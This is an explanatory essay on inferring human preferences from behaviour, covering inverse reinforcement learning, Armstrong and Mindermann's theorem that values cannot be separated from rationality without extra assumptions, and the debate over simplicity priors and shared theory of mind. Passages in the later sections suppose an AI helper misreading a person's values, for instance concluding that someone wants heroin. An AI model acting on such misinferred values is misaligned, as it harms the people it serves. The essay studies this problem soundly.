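# Whether people can separate values from rationality when they infer each other's preferences

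## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

People routinely infer what others want by watching what they do, but this task is hard to describe exactly. When a smoker says she wants to quit and then lights another cigarette, she may value smoking more than she admits, or she may value her health and fail to act on it. Her behavior fits both explanations, so anyone who wants to know her values also has to judge how well she pursues them.

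Her situation is common. Using a 2022 national survey, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues estimated in *Adult Smoking Cessation* that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked wanted to quit, and that 53.3% had tried. Fewer than one in ten succeed in a given year, according to the CDC, the US public health agency.

The choice between the two accounts has practical consequences even where they predict the same behaviour. In economists' "rational addiction" model, smokers look ahead and weigh the later harms of the habit. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, changed only the smokers' preferences, making them inconsistent over time, so that a person's plans and later choices can conflict. The altered model still yielded the predictions about forward-looking behaviour that economists had been testing. But the best tax on cigarettes was at least a dollar a pack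 higher, because smokers in the altered model harm themselves in ways that a government has reason to correct.

### Policy, reward function and planner

The terms for stating the problem precisely come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents to collect reward. A situation is a state, *s*, and something the agent can do there is an action, *a*. A policy, π, describes what an agent does in every state. The smoker's policy covers what she does over coffee, after dinner and when a colleague offers her a cigarette. It also covers situations she has not yet been in. We write π(*s*) for the action she takes in state *s* if she always does the same thing there, and π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that she takes action *a* if her behaviour varies.

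A reward function, *R*, formally represents an agent's values. It assigns a number, *R*(*s*, *a*), to how good it is for the agent to take action *a* in state *s*. The definition doesn't require the agent to know this number or to feel anything in particular.

A planner, *p*, is the process, rational or biased, that turns a person's values, expressed as a reward function *R*, into behaviour, expressed as a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use this formulation in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and put all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias into *p*. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are called a decomposition of it. The smoker's behaviour has at least two decompositions: a love of smoking with a competent planner, and a love of health with a planner that gives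 in to temptation.

Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists have studied extensively, is a candidate for the planner that gives in. Under this model, a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k sets how impatient they are. With D in days and k = 1, they take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they switch and take the $100. Similarly, a smoker who plans this way can sincerely resolve at breakfast not to smoke in the evening, and then smoke that evening, even though her reward function hasn't changed.

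### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function for which observed behaviour is optimal. They suggested using the solution to teach a machine a skill by letting it watch an expert, or to discover what a natural system is optimising.

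Recovering the reward function has an advantage over copying the behaviour, because values carry over to places the person has never been. Knowing how much a cyclist dislikes hills helps predict her route through an unfamiliar town, where a record of her past turns is of little use. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which is in route planning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%.

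Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, and nobody behaves optimally all the time. Taken strictly, the assumption would force an observer to discard the true reward function the first time the person slipped. The usual repair is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often, though not always:

P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus what the agent can expect afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all available actions makes the probabilities sum to one. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. For a given β, the odds between any two actions depend only on the difference in their values, so the further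 an action falls short of the best one, the less often she picks it.

Researchers agree less about what the randomness represents than about the formula itself. The usual reading is that it represents error. Rawat and Rust show that economists reached the same formula by assuming instead that the agent always takes the best option but has passing reasons the observer cannot see. In much of machine learning, the randomness is part of the objective, and the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Suppose the formula gives the smoker a 27% chance of lighting up on a given evening, and she does. One reader can call it a slip, and another can say that it was worth it after the day she had. They have the same data and the same formula but disagree about whether she made a mistake.

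### The same computation in the head

An influential account of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, holds that people do much the same thing when they watch each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that an observer carries a model of how goals produce actions and runs it backwards. They compare this to vision, which has to recover a scene from an image when physics only runs from scene to image. The tool for running the model backwards is Bayes' rule:

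P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left-hand side is how probable a goal is once the observer has seen the actions. On the right, the likelihood is how probable those actions would be if the person had that goal. This probability comes from the assumption of noisy rationality. The prior is how probable the goal was before the observer saw the actions.

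Later work widened what the observer infers. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that simultaneously infers what a person believes, wants and can see from how they move. Jara-Ettinger (2019) argued for treating theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Some recent systems use a language model for part of the inference. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model proposes what an agent might prefer and estimates how the agent would act given each preference. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each preference given the agent's observed actions.

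Suppose a friend thinks the smoker values a cigarette either one unit more than abstaining or one unit less. With β = 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that she smokes on any occasion if she values smoking more, and a 27% chance if she values abstaining more. Because the smoker says she wants to quit, the friend starts out 80% confident that she values abstaining more. When the smoker lights a cigarette, the friend multiplies each prior by its likelihood, getting 0.2 × 0.73 ≈ 0.15 for valuing smoking more and 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.22 for valuing abstaining more. Rescaling these to sum to one raises the probability that she values smoking more from 20% to 40%. A second cigarette raises it to 65%, and a fifth to 97%.

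Five cigarettes have nearly outweighed what the smoker said about herself. The arithmetic is correct, but the likelihood treats every lapse as an independent accident, and a long run of accidents in the same direction seems implausible. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) makes this point with a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model that ignores systematic bias can predict her choices well and still get her values wrong. More generally, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) notes that designers of systems that interact with people commonly assume rationality with some randomness, although psychologists have documented systematic departures from rationality since the 1970s.

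The friend could instead allow for temptation, with a revised hypothesis that the smoker values abstaining but her planner gives in to a cigarette within reach 73% of the time. Each cigarette she smokes is then equally probable whether she values smoking or not, so the friend's estimate stays at 20% however many she smokes, and any other starting estimate would also stay unchanged.

So the answer depends heavily on which explanations the observer is prepared to consider. In another example from Baker and colleagues, a woman walking down the street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. An observer who assumes she has a single fixed goal has to treat the turn as noise. If goals can change, she may have changed her mind, and if people run errands on the way to somewhere else, she may have posted a letter. How much of her behaviour counts as error depends on the range of goals the observer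 considers.

### What more observation can and cannot settle

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew from the start that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell treated this as a key issue and suggested rules of thumb for choosing among them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later showed that much of the ambiguity is either harmless or can be resolved.

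The harmless part is mostly a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every possible environment. Amin and Singh also include the agent who is indifferent to everything. Such an agent might do anything, so no experiment can rule out indifference, and they require a method to work only for agents who care about something.

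Some of the ambiguity can be removed, because it comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* that lies on one of the shortest routes. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles for *y* when *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* is at most four, then *y* has value to it, and the experimenter learns roughly how much compared with *x*. Similarly, if the smoker only ever smokes on the balcony with friends, an observer cannot tell whether she likes the nicotine or the company, but can find out by seeing what she does when she is alone.

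An experimenter with complete control over the environment can recover an agent's reward function to any desired precision, up to the choice of units. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the states the agent likes most and least. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Inference from a single environment is much less accurate. In simulated mazes of 100 squares with a top reward of 10, the best single-maze method Amin and Singh tried was off by more than 5 on the square it estimated worst.

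Observers face much the same problem when an agent's choices are noisy, the case that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes what remains unknown after unlimited data from one environment. Adding a bonus for entering any state and subtracting it, adjusted for delay, when the agent leaves has no effect on behaviour, so an observer can't tell whether the agent's rewards include such a bonus. Observing the agent in a second environment helps here too. Rawat and Rust cite Cao and colleagues' proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the rewards up to a constant.

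All these results assume that the observer knows the agent's planner. Amin and Singh's agent behaves optimally in every maze, and Cao and colleagues' agent follows the noisy-choice rule. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens when the observer knows neither the planner nor the reward function, and found a different kind of ambiguity, which watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove. They proved that even if the observer knows the entire policy, and so could predict every cigarette in advance, any reward function is compatible with that policy, given a suitable planner.

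Further facts about the smoker's behavior would not settle what she wants. Suppose she throws her cigarettes away every Sunday. Most people would see this as good evidence that she wants to stop, but it is evidence only if they already assume that she is thinking clearly on Sundays and lapsing when she smokes during the week. An observer who assumes the reverse would conclude that she enjoys smoking and has a weekly attack of guilt. If both observers watched her for more weeks, they would see the same pattern, and each could keep their original interpretation.

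Yet most people would quickly decide what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other to be irrational and often agree in these judgements, although agreement alone does not make the judgements right. If behaviour cannot supply the missing assumptions, where do people get them, and could a machine get them the same way?

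## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from rationality

Suppose someone keeps both tea and coffee in the cupboard and makes tea on 73% of mornings. Her odds of choosing tea are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. Under noisy rationality, the natural logarithm of those odds equals β times the difference in value between the two drinks, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1:

β × (*Q*(tea) − *Q*(coffee)) ≈ 1

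Her choices determine this product but neither of its factors. She may prefer tea by a tenth of a unit and choose carefully (β = 10), or prefer it by ten units and choose carelessly (β = 0.1). Because two negative numbers can also multiply to 1, she may even prefer coffee by one unit and have a β of −1, which would make her pick the worse drink more often than the better one. All three accounts predict her choices equally well, however many of them an observer records.

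The general rule is that choices stay the same if every reward doubles and β halves, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) explains. This is partly the matter of units that Amin and Singh set aside, which is harmless only while β stays the same from one choice to the next. Suppose the tea drinker also picks a novel over a newspaper on 95% of evenings. The logarithm of those odds is about 3, so with a constant β she cares three times as much about the novel as about the tea. If she is half asleep at breakfast, and her morning β is a third of her evening β, she cares about both equally. A housemate deciding whether to walk to the shop in the rain for more tea can't tell from the two percentages which is true.

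Ruling out a negative β also requires an assumption. Pitis derives the noisy-choice formula from a short list of axioms. One of them, monotonicity, requires better actions to have higher probability, which makes β positive. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for how an agent should choose, rather than as a description of how people do. Nearly everyone would accept monotonicity for a tea drinker, but they would be assuming it before they observed any choices, since no number of observed breakfasts could establish it.

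What an observer infers also depends on which options they think she has. Suppose the cupboard holds three similar teas and one coffee, and she values all four equally. The formula then gives a 75% chance that she picks tea, so an observer who thinks she is choosing between just two drinks, tea and coffee, would wrongly infer that she prefers tea. Pitis describes such near-duplicates as the main case in which the formula's central axiom fails.

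### Any values fit any behaviour

All of these accounts still use the noisy-choice formula. In the NeurIPS 2018 version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the formula and allowed any planner. In their setting, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a policy picks one action in each state, though they note that the setting can also imitate random behaviour. The observer knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if they form a decomposition of it.

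Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The proof is to let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

The smoker from the previous section smokes during the week and throws her cigarettes away every Sunday. She might value her health, nicotine, or something unrelated to smoking. Any of these values fits what her friends see if it is paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour regardless of what she values. Her behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

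Her behaviour doesn't rule out many planners either. The other half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce a policy, some reward function makes it do so. The friends can therefore rule out only planners that wouldn't produce her behaviour under any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and a reader may feel cheated by it, because nobody's mind works like the planner in the proof. That is true, but it is a belief about planners, and the friends didn't get it from her policy. The same gap shows up in the Bayesian calculation. To work out how probable a policy is if someone has certain values, an observer has to add up over all the planners that person might have:

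P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) × P(*p*)

The last term is the probability of each planner before any observation. The left-hand side is undefined without it, so an observer has to choose a value before using Bayes' rule. The friend in the previous section considered two planners for a smoker who values abstaining, a noisy one that smokes on 27% of occasions and a tempted one that smokes on 73%. If he gives the tempted planner a probability of 10%, her first cigarette had a 32% chance. If he gives that planner 90%, the chance was 68%.

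Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot conclude how things ought to be from a description of how they are without a further premise.

### What a cautious helper can achieve

Not knowing someone's values would matter less if a cautious helper could do tolerably well whatever they were. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already shown that this is impossible in a closely related problem, where a machine sees its rewards only through a channel that may distort them in any way. They measured performance by regret, which is how much less an agent earns than it could have earned had it known the true rewards. They proved that if any distortion is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy available. Armstrong and Mindermann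 carry the result over to people, with the unknown planner in the place of the distorting channel:

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)

Here π is the helper's policy and π′ is any policy the helper could have followed. The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image, in which everything good is bad to the same degree. For example, a helper might control whether the smoker has cigarettes on each of ten evenings. If the smoker wants to smoke, an evening with cigarettes is worth 1 to her and an evening without them is worth 0. If she wants to abstain, these values are swapped. A helper who hides the cigarettes every evening scores 10 if she wants to abstain and 0 if she wants to smoke. A helper who hides them every other evening scores 5 either way. Whatever the helper does, the two scores add up to 10, so on one of the hypotheses the helper falls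 at least 5 short of the best possible score, which is half the largest possible shortfall of 10.

The bound applies only to the worst case. A helper with good reason to think that the smoker wants to abstain can hide the cigarettes every evening and expect to do well. The question is whether anything other than an assumption about the smoker's planner could provide such a reason. The most promising candidate is simplicity. One of the three reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft thought that the regret result added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved, and advised them to focus on simplicity.

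### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Scientists constantly have more hypotheses than their data can separate, and they usually prefer the simple ones. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10 or with 37, and nearly everyone would bet on 10. Kolmogorov complexity measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A simplicity prior makes the preference for simple hypotheses precise by giving more weight to shorter programs, typically halving the probability with each extra bit.

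Armstrong and Mindermann use three decompositions, which they call degenerate, to show that such a prior need not rule out the planner in the proof of Theorem 1 as contrived. Two of them use a reward function, *R*π, built from the person's policy. It gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else.

| Planner | Reward function | The smoker on this account | What a helper who maximised the reward would do |
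|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing, and smokes because that is what she does | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | *R*π | She wants to do exactly what she does, cigarettes and Sunday clear-outs included, and never slips | Keep her to her present habits |
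| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −*R*π | She dislikes everything she does and unfailingly picks the worst option | Stop her from doing whatever she would otherwise do |

All three produce her policy exactly, and all three are short. To see why, start from any compatible pair, such as the one her friends would accept, in which she values her health and gives in to temptation. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, and "apply this to that" is a short instruction. So anyone who has a program for the pair can get a program for her policy by adding very little. From there, a few more short instructions wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero. If *K* is the length of the shortest program and *c* is the small cost of these steps, then for every compatible pair (*p*, *R*):

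*K*(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. No explanation of the smoker's behaviour, however sensible, can be more than *c* bits shorter than the degenerate ones.

The size of *c* depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the sensible decomposition has the one-character name "0" and all the others are enormously long. They therefore prove the result for "reasonable" languages, those in which *c* is intuitively low, and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. An ordinary language can probably express these steps briefly, but small differences in length have a large effect under a simplicity prior. If *c* were 20 bits, a sensible explanation could still be about a million times more probable than a degenerate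 one. The reviewer who doubted the novelty of the regret result similarly complained that the constant in the draft could be large enough to make the result unimpressive.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. An observer might penalise running time as well as length, since the greedy pair is slow to run. Its planner has to run the person's policy once for every available action to compare their rewards. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. They also sketch a greedy planner that detects the policy inside the reward function's code and runs it just once. Penalising only complicated reward functions does not exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and penalising only complicated planners does not exclude the greedy one. Some people suggested to them that the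 planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures, such as a smoker who is indifferent to everything from Monday to Thursday and greedy from Friday to Sunday.

### The sensible explanation and its negation

The reversed preference in the tea and coffee example can be constructed for any planner *p*. Armstrong and Mindermann define a negated planner, −*p*, which responds to a reward function *R* as *p* would respond to −*R*. If *p* and *R* together produce someone's behaviour, so do −*p* and −*R*, because the two negations cancel. For the tea drinker, this means changing the sign of both β and the values.

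Suppose the sensible explanation of the smoker's behaviour is that she values her health, plans for it on Sundays, and gives in when a cigarette is within reach. The negated explanation is that she wants to be ill, carefully works against this wish on Sundays by throwing her cigarettes away, and smokes during the week because her resolve to thwart herself fails. This is absurd as an account of a person, but a program for it needs only two minus signs added to the program for the sensible explanation.

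A simplicity prior may still slightly favour one explanation. If negation adds three bits, the sensible explanation is eight times as probable as its negation, which would be enough for a helper that maximises expected reward to act on the sensible one. But the negated explanation could instead be three bits shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the two explanations are within *c* bits of each other, and which is shorter depends on the language. Whether the helper gives the smoker cigarettes or takes them away could therefore depend on how a programming language handles minus signs, which is not a good reason to do either.

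### What remains a conjecture

The results so far have proofs, though some assume that the language is reasonable. Together they imply that the sensible explanation is one of many, with nothing to single it out. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a simplicity prior would count against it. An explanation a thousand bits longer than its rivals would start with a probability 2^1000 times smaller. They call this stronger claim a conjecture, and their support for it is mostly qualitative. They count an explanation as sensible if it fits human judgements about rationality, and anyone who could define that formally would already be close to solving the problem.

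The main argument concerns how detailed human error is. In an experiment on anchoring (the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement), the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full decomposition of behaviour into values and rationality has to include how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

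Armstrong and Mindermann add that much of this detail depends on who is judging. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. If two judges can separate the same policy into values and rationality differently, the result must depend on the judge as well as the person judged. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to values without finding one, which Armstrong and Mindermann treat as evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

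Armstrong later summarised the case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour, so an observer who has only the behaviour must get the rest elsewhere. A commenter doubted this because behaviour also contains a great deal of information. Armstrong replied that "humans are always fully rational" already explains all human behaviour, and more simply than any account that includes biases.

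### Whether the sensible explanation could be the simplest one

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that the conjecture does not follow from these arguments. He agreed that the degenerate explanations are short, but pointed out that each contains a copy of the person's policy. The shortest program that generates the smoker's policy might work by describing what she values and how she goes wrong. In that case the sensible explanation is the shortest, and the degenerate ones are slightly longer because they contain that same program and a little more code.

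If so, the intricacy of human error doesn't matter, because a person's behaviour is also intricate and any program that reproduces it will be long. It also doesn't matter that a decomposition carries more information than a policy, because extra information need not make a program longer. Kokotajlo's example was that "20 digits of 9's" is shorter than the number written out, even though it also shows a reader how to spell "digits".

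Kokotajlo supported the objection with an analogy from physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an observer explains behaviour by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics also allows degenerate explanations, in which either the laws or the initial conditions list everything that ever happens and the other contributes nothing. Physicists have also searched for a long time without finding a complete theory. Kokotajlo said that if Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments were good, they would also show that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

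Armstrong's reply began with the biases. A planner and a reward function together determine how far the person falls short of her own values in every situation. In the degenerate explanations this shortfall is trivial because it is the same everywhere. It is zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and one unit at every step for the anti-greedy pair. In the sensible explanation it varies from one situation to the next. Armstrong compared the two cases to compressed files, one of which unpacks into a picture and the other into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. The second file has to be bigger unless the second picture is easy to work out from the first.

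Kokotajlo answered that this argument assumed its conclusion. If the shortest way to produce the behaviour already goes through the person's values and errors, then describing those values and errors needs no extra information. Armstrong granted that this was possible, but said that somebody would have to show a simple way to derive a person's biases from her behaviour, and that the lack of one so far was evidence against the possibility.

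That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people would have failed to find the answer in practice whether or not Kokotajlo was right. "Find the shortest program that produces this behaviour and see how it divides" is a very short recipe, but nobody could carry it out for a human being because the search would take far too long.

A better reason to doubt the hypothesis is that whatever produces human behaviour may not divide neatly into values and planning. Another participant in the discussion thought that physics may run on simple laws, but would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads driving their behaviour. Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor would fail, partly for this reason. He expected the simplest account of a person to have many components, and people to disagree about which of them a helper should serve and which it should correct.

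Armstrong had a separate reply based on the negated explanation, which holds even if the sensible explanation is among the shortest. Kokotajlo objected that anyone can negate two parts of any theory so that the changes cancel, and that this has never stopped scientists from using Occam's razor. Armstrong took the razor's success elsewhere as a sign that preferences are different.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* develops this contrast more fully. Suppose that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists will never find evidence against the angels, but they can ignore the question because both theories give the same predictions, and predictions are what they want. Someone who wants to help the smoker needs more than predictions, because two explanations that predict exactly the same smoking can lead a helper to do opposite things. One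 commenter gave the example of a person who has never tried heroin. After trying it she would act as if she wanted more, so a machine could conclude that she wants heroin now and that her failure to try it is a mistake.

Kokotajlo anticipated part of this. Physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and a theory with empty initial conditions and a list of events for laws is useless for working that out. Physicists can set up new initial conditions and watch the same laws operate on them, and they have done so many times. The smoker's friends, however, see only one planner working on one reward function. To run the equivalent experiment, they would have to change her values without changing how she pursues them, and know that they had done so.

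Armstrong also said he was not much worried about the three degenerate explanations in particular, because two bits of information would exclude them. But he thought that explanations almost as bad would remain, such as one in which a smoker is indifferent to everything except on Sundays, and that excluding those would take more information. By the time an observer had excluded them all, they would in effect have written the sensible explanation by hand. This reply assumes that the sensible explanation is not the shortest by a clear margin, which is the point in dispute. If it were, the observer could exclude the bad explanations simply by choosing the shortest.

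Kokotajlo and Armstrong ended the exchange without agreeing. Kokotajlo did not believe his own hypothesis but still held that nobody had ruled it out, while Armstrong held that its defenders had yet to give a reason for it. Another participant suggested treating what people say about their own values as further evidence, and Armstrong answered that an observer has to interpret speech too. The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproved.

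Theorem 1, the regret bound and the negated explanation do not depend on it, and they are enough to show that an observer needs some assumption about planners. Researchers still work on that basis. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, cites Armstrong and Mindermann, and Everitt and colleagues, to support the view that methods that use only behaviour need strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour.

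### What people's agreement shows

The theorem applies to the smoker's friends as much as to a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further priors that they did not learn from observation, because neither behaviour nor simplicity can account for how often people agree in their judgements of each other. Armstrong later attributed this agreement to a shared theory of mind, which makes a decomposition feel simple to people even though it would be very hard to write as a program.

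The first step of this argument is sound, and statisticians have a general form of it. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) deals with models in which the data can determine one quantity but not another. Once an observer knows the first quantity, more data do not change the observer's probabilities for the second. For example, two friends might start with different views of what the smoker's behaviour would show. One thinks that if she behaves in a certain way for her whole life, there is an 80% chance that she values her health, and the other thinks the chance is 30%. If they then learn that she will behave in exactly that way, they will still be at 80% and 30%, and they would agree only if they had started with the same probability. They can still learn about her values from her behaviour when their assumptions connect the two, as a friend who assumes that she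 thinks clearly on Sundays can learn from what she does then.

The friends don't need to share all their assumptions to agree about the smoker's values, however, as long as those assumptions imply the same values in her case. One may think that she discounts the future hyperbolically, and the other that the sight of a packet of cigarettes overwhelms her. They attribute different planners to her and would predict different behaviour if she moved to a house where nobody smoked, but both would say that she wants to quit.

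Agreement also doesn't show that the shared assumptions are true. A hundred friends who all assume that people plan clearly on Sundays and lapse during the week provide hardly more evidence about the smoker than one friend does, because if the assumption is wrong, they all make the same mistake. The study of Americans and Indians shows that this is a real concern. If members of each group largely agree with one another, but the two groups explain the same act in incompatible ways, then at least one group agrees on something false.

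## The view that shared minds and shared priors solve the problem

Many people who hear about Theorem 1 feel that it must be wrong, because they work out what others want all the time. Armstrong also found the result counter-intuitive at first, and he set out the critics' case in *Is my result wrong*. People often agree with an observer's account of what they want, and the observer can then predict what they will do. The observer seems to have inferred preferences from behaviour, which is impossible without further assumptions according to the theorem.

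Armstrong answers that observers do make further assumptions, but rarely notice them because nearly everyone makes the same ones. On this view, evolution gave people similar ways of judging themselves and each other, which provide the information that behaviour alone does not. The smoker's friends can therefore agree about her without having discussed her.

### Two modules

Armstrong's version has two parts. An empathy module, E, takes a record of someone's behaviour and returns an estimate of their preferences. A prediction module takes that estimate and returns what the person will do next. Suppose H and J are two observers of a person K. Let hₖ be the history of K's behaviour in typical circumstances, and ȟₖ the same history as K knows it from the inside, with all the deliberation that nobody else saw. Armstrong's claim is that

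Eₕ(hₖ) ≈ Eⱼ(hₖ) ≈ Eₖ(ȟₖ)

If K is the smoker, the first near-equality means that two friends who have watched her will reach roughly the same verdict. The second means that she will reach it too, although she also remembers the evening she held a cigarette for ten minutes before lighting it.

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong attributes this agreement to people using the same type of machinery to assess one another, and to each person tending to assess others with the machinery they use on themselves. He calls natural selection "lazy" because it did not build separate machinery for each job. He chooses obvious examples. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, they are probably angry with you. If somebody tells you an intimate secret, they probably trust you. Drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. This last example is a judgement about how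 well people plan rather than what they want, and most drinkers would accept it themselves.

In effect, the empathy module gives each observer the probabilities for planners that the Bayesian calculation needed, and these probabilities are similar across observers. Armstrong therefore thinks both sides are right, because the theorem holds but people can infer preferences from behaviour using the assumptions they share.

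### Treating people as informative about each other

Armstrong proposes an explicit normative assumption that if H and K are both human, H's models of K's preferences and rationality are informative about K's actual preferences and rationality.

A friend's report can be informative without always being correct. Suppose a friend says that the smoker wants to quit, and that friends say this about 80% of the people who want to quit and 20% of those who don't. An observer who began at 50% should move to 80%. Someone who thought the two percentages were the other way round would move to 20%. Nobody can tell from behaviour which of them is right, because checking the friends' accuracy would require already knowing who really wants to quit. The assumption that friends' reports are informative is therefore a premise, though most people already accept it.

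None of the smoker's friends has ever thought that she is indifferent to everything, or that she wants to be ill and keeps acting against that wish. An observer who trusts their judgement can discard the degenerate and negated explanations without listing them.

The restriction to humans also matters. Armstrong had earlier described artificial agents that showed anchoring, which counted as a bias in some and a preference in others. He agreed that one of these agents looked ridiculous, but only to someone who thought of it as human.

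### One's own mind as the model

Simulation theory is one account of how an empathy module might work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She imagines being in her opponent's position, uses her own decision-making to choose a move based on the opponent's likely beliefs and goals, and attributes that decision to the opponent. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the idea in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an influential early defender. They were arguing against the "theory theory", the view that people understand each other by applying tacit knowledge about how minds work.

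An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that this body of knowledge may be unnecessary. To predict what someone will do after losing a credit card, a theory theorist needs a stored law that people act to prevent something bad when they foresee it, can prevent it, and see no worse consequence of doing so. But to predict their own response, people just imagine that they have lost the card. If that works, it should also work for predicting others who reason as they do.

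An observer who simulates doesn't need to learn a planner, because she can run her own. The long list of possible planners shrinks to one:

P(π | *R*) ≈ P(π | *R*, own planner)

Her planner already has its quirks built in, so she doesn't need a detailed account of anchoring if irrelevant numbers sway her about as much as they sway other people. Similarly, a friend who has failed to give up biscuits can guess, without a formula for hyperbolic discounting, what the smoker will do with an open packet of cigarettes in front of her.

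Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues that observers by default treat other people as sharing even their inputs, meaning the same facts and preferences, and make corrections when predictions fail. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the previous one and stores only the differences. If a woman steps aside to avoid a puddle, the observer explains her movement by the puddle, without first attributing to her a belief about it. This default resembles the philosophical principle of charity, which is to interpret others as mostly reasonable and mostly like oneself. It misleads when the other person is different from the observer.

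The evidence for simulation is suggestive. Gordon cites experiments in which watching someone else's movement interfered with people's own movements, especially when the observed movement had a visible goal, as one would expect if a single system handles both observing and producing movement. But he also notes that Baker and colleagues, who described inverse planning as the use of a theory, accepted that simulation would fit their data equally well. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols objected to simulation by pointing to cases where people who lacked some piece of psychological knowledge predicted behaviour wrongly, which shouldn't happen if they were simply using the same mental processes as the people whose behaviour they predicted. According to the Stanford entry, the force of this objection is unclear because of problems with methods and interpretation. Several researchers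 now think that people simulate in some contexts and theorise in others.

To simulate someone else by running her own planner on their values, an observer must already have separated that planner from her own values. If the friend's pull towards the biscuits is a desire, it is one of his values, and he should remove it when he simulates someone who doesn't like biscuits. If it is a failure of control, it is part of his planner and should stay. His simulation predicts that the smoker will light up, but whether he calls this a choice or a lapse depends on how he judges the same pull in himself. So the smoker's friends agree about her partly because they distinguish desires from failures of control in similar ways in their own lives.

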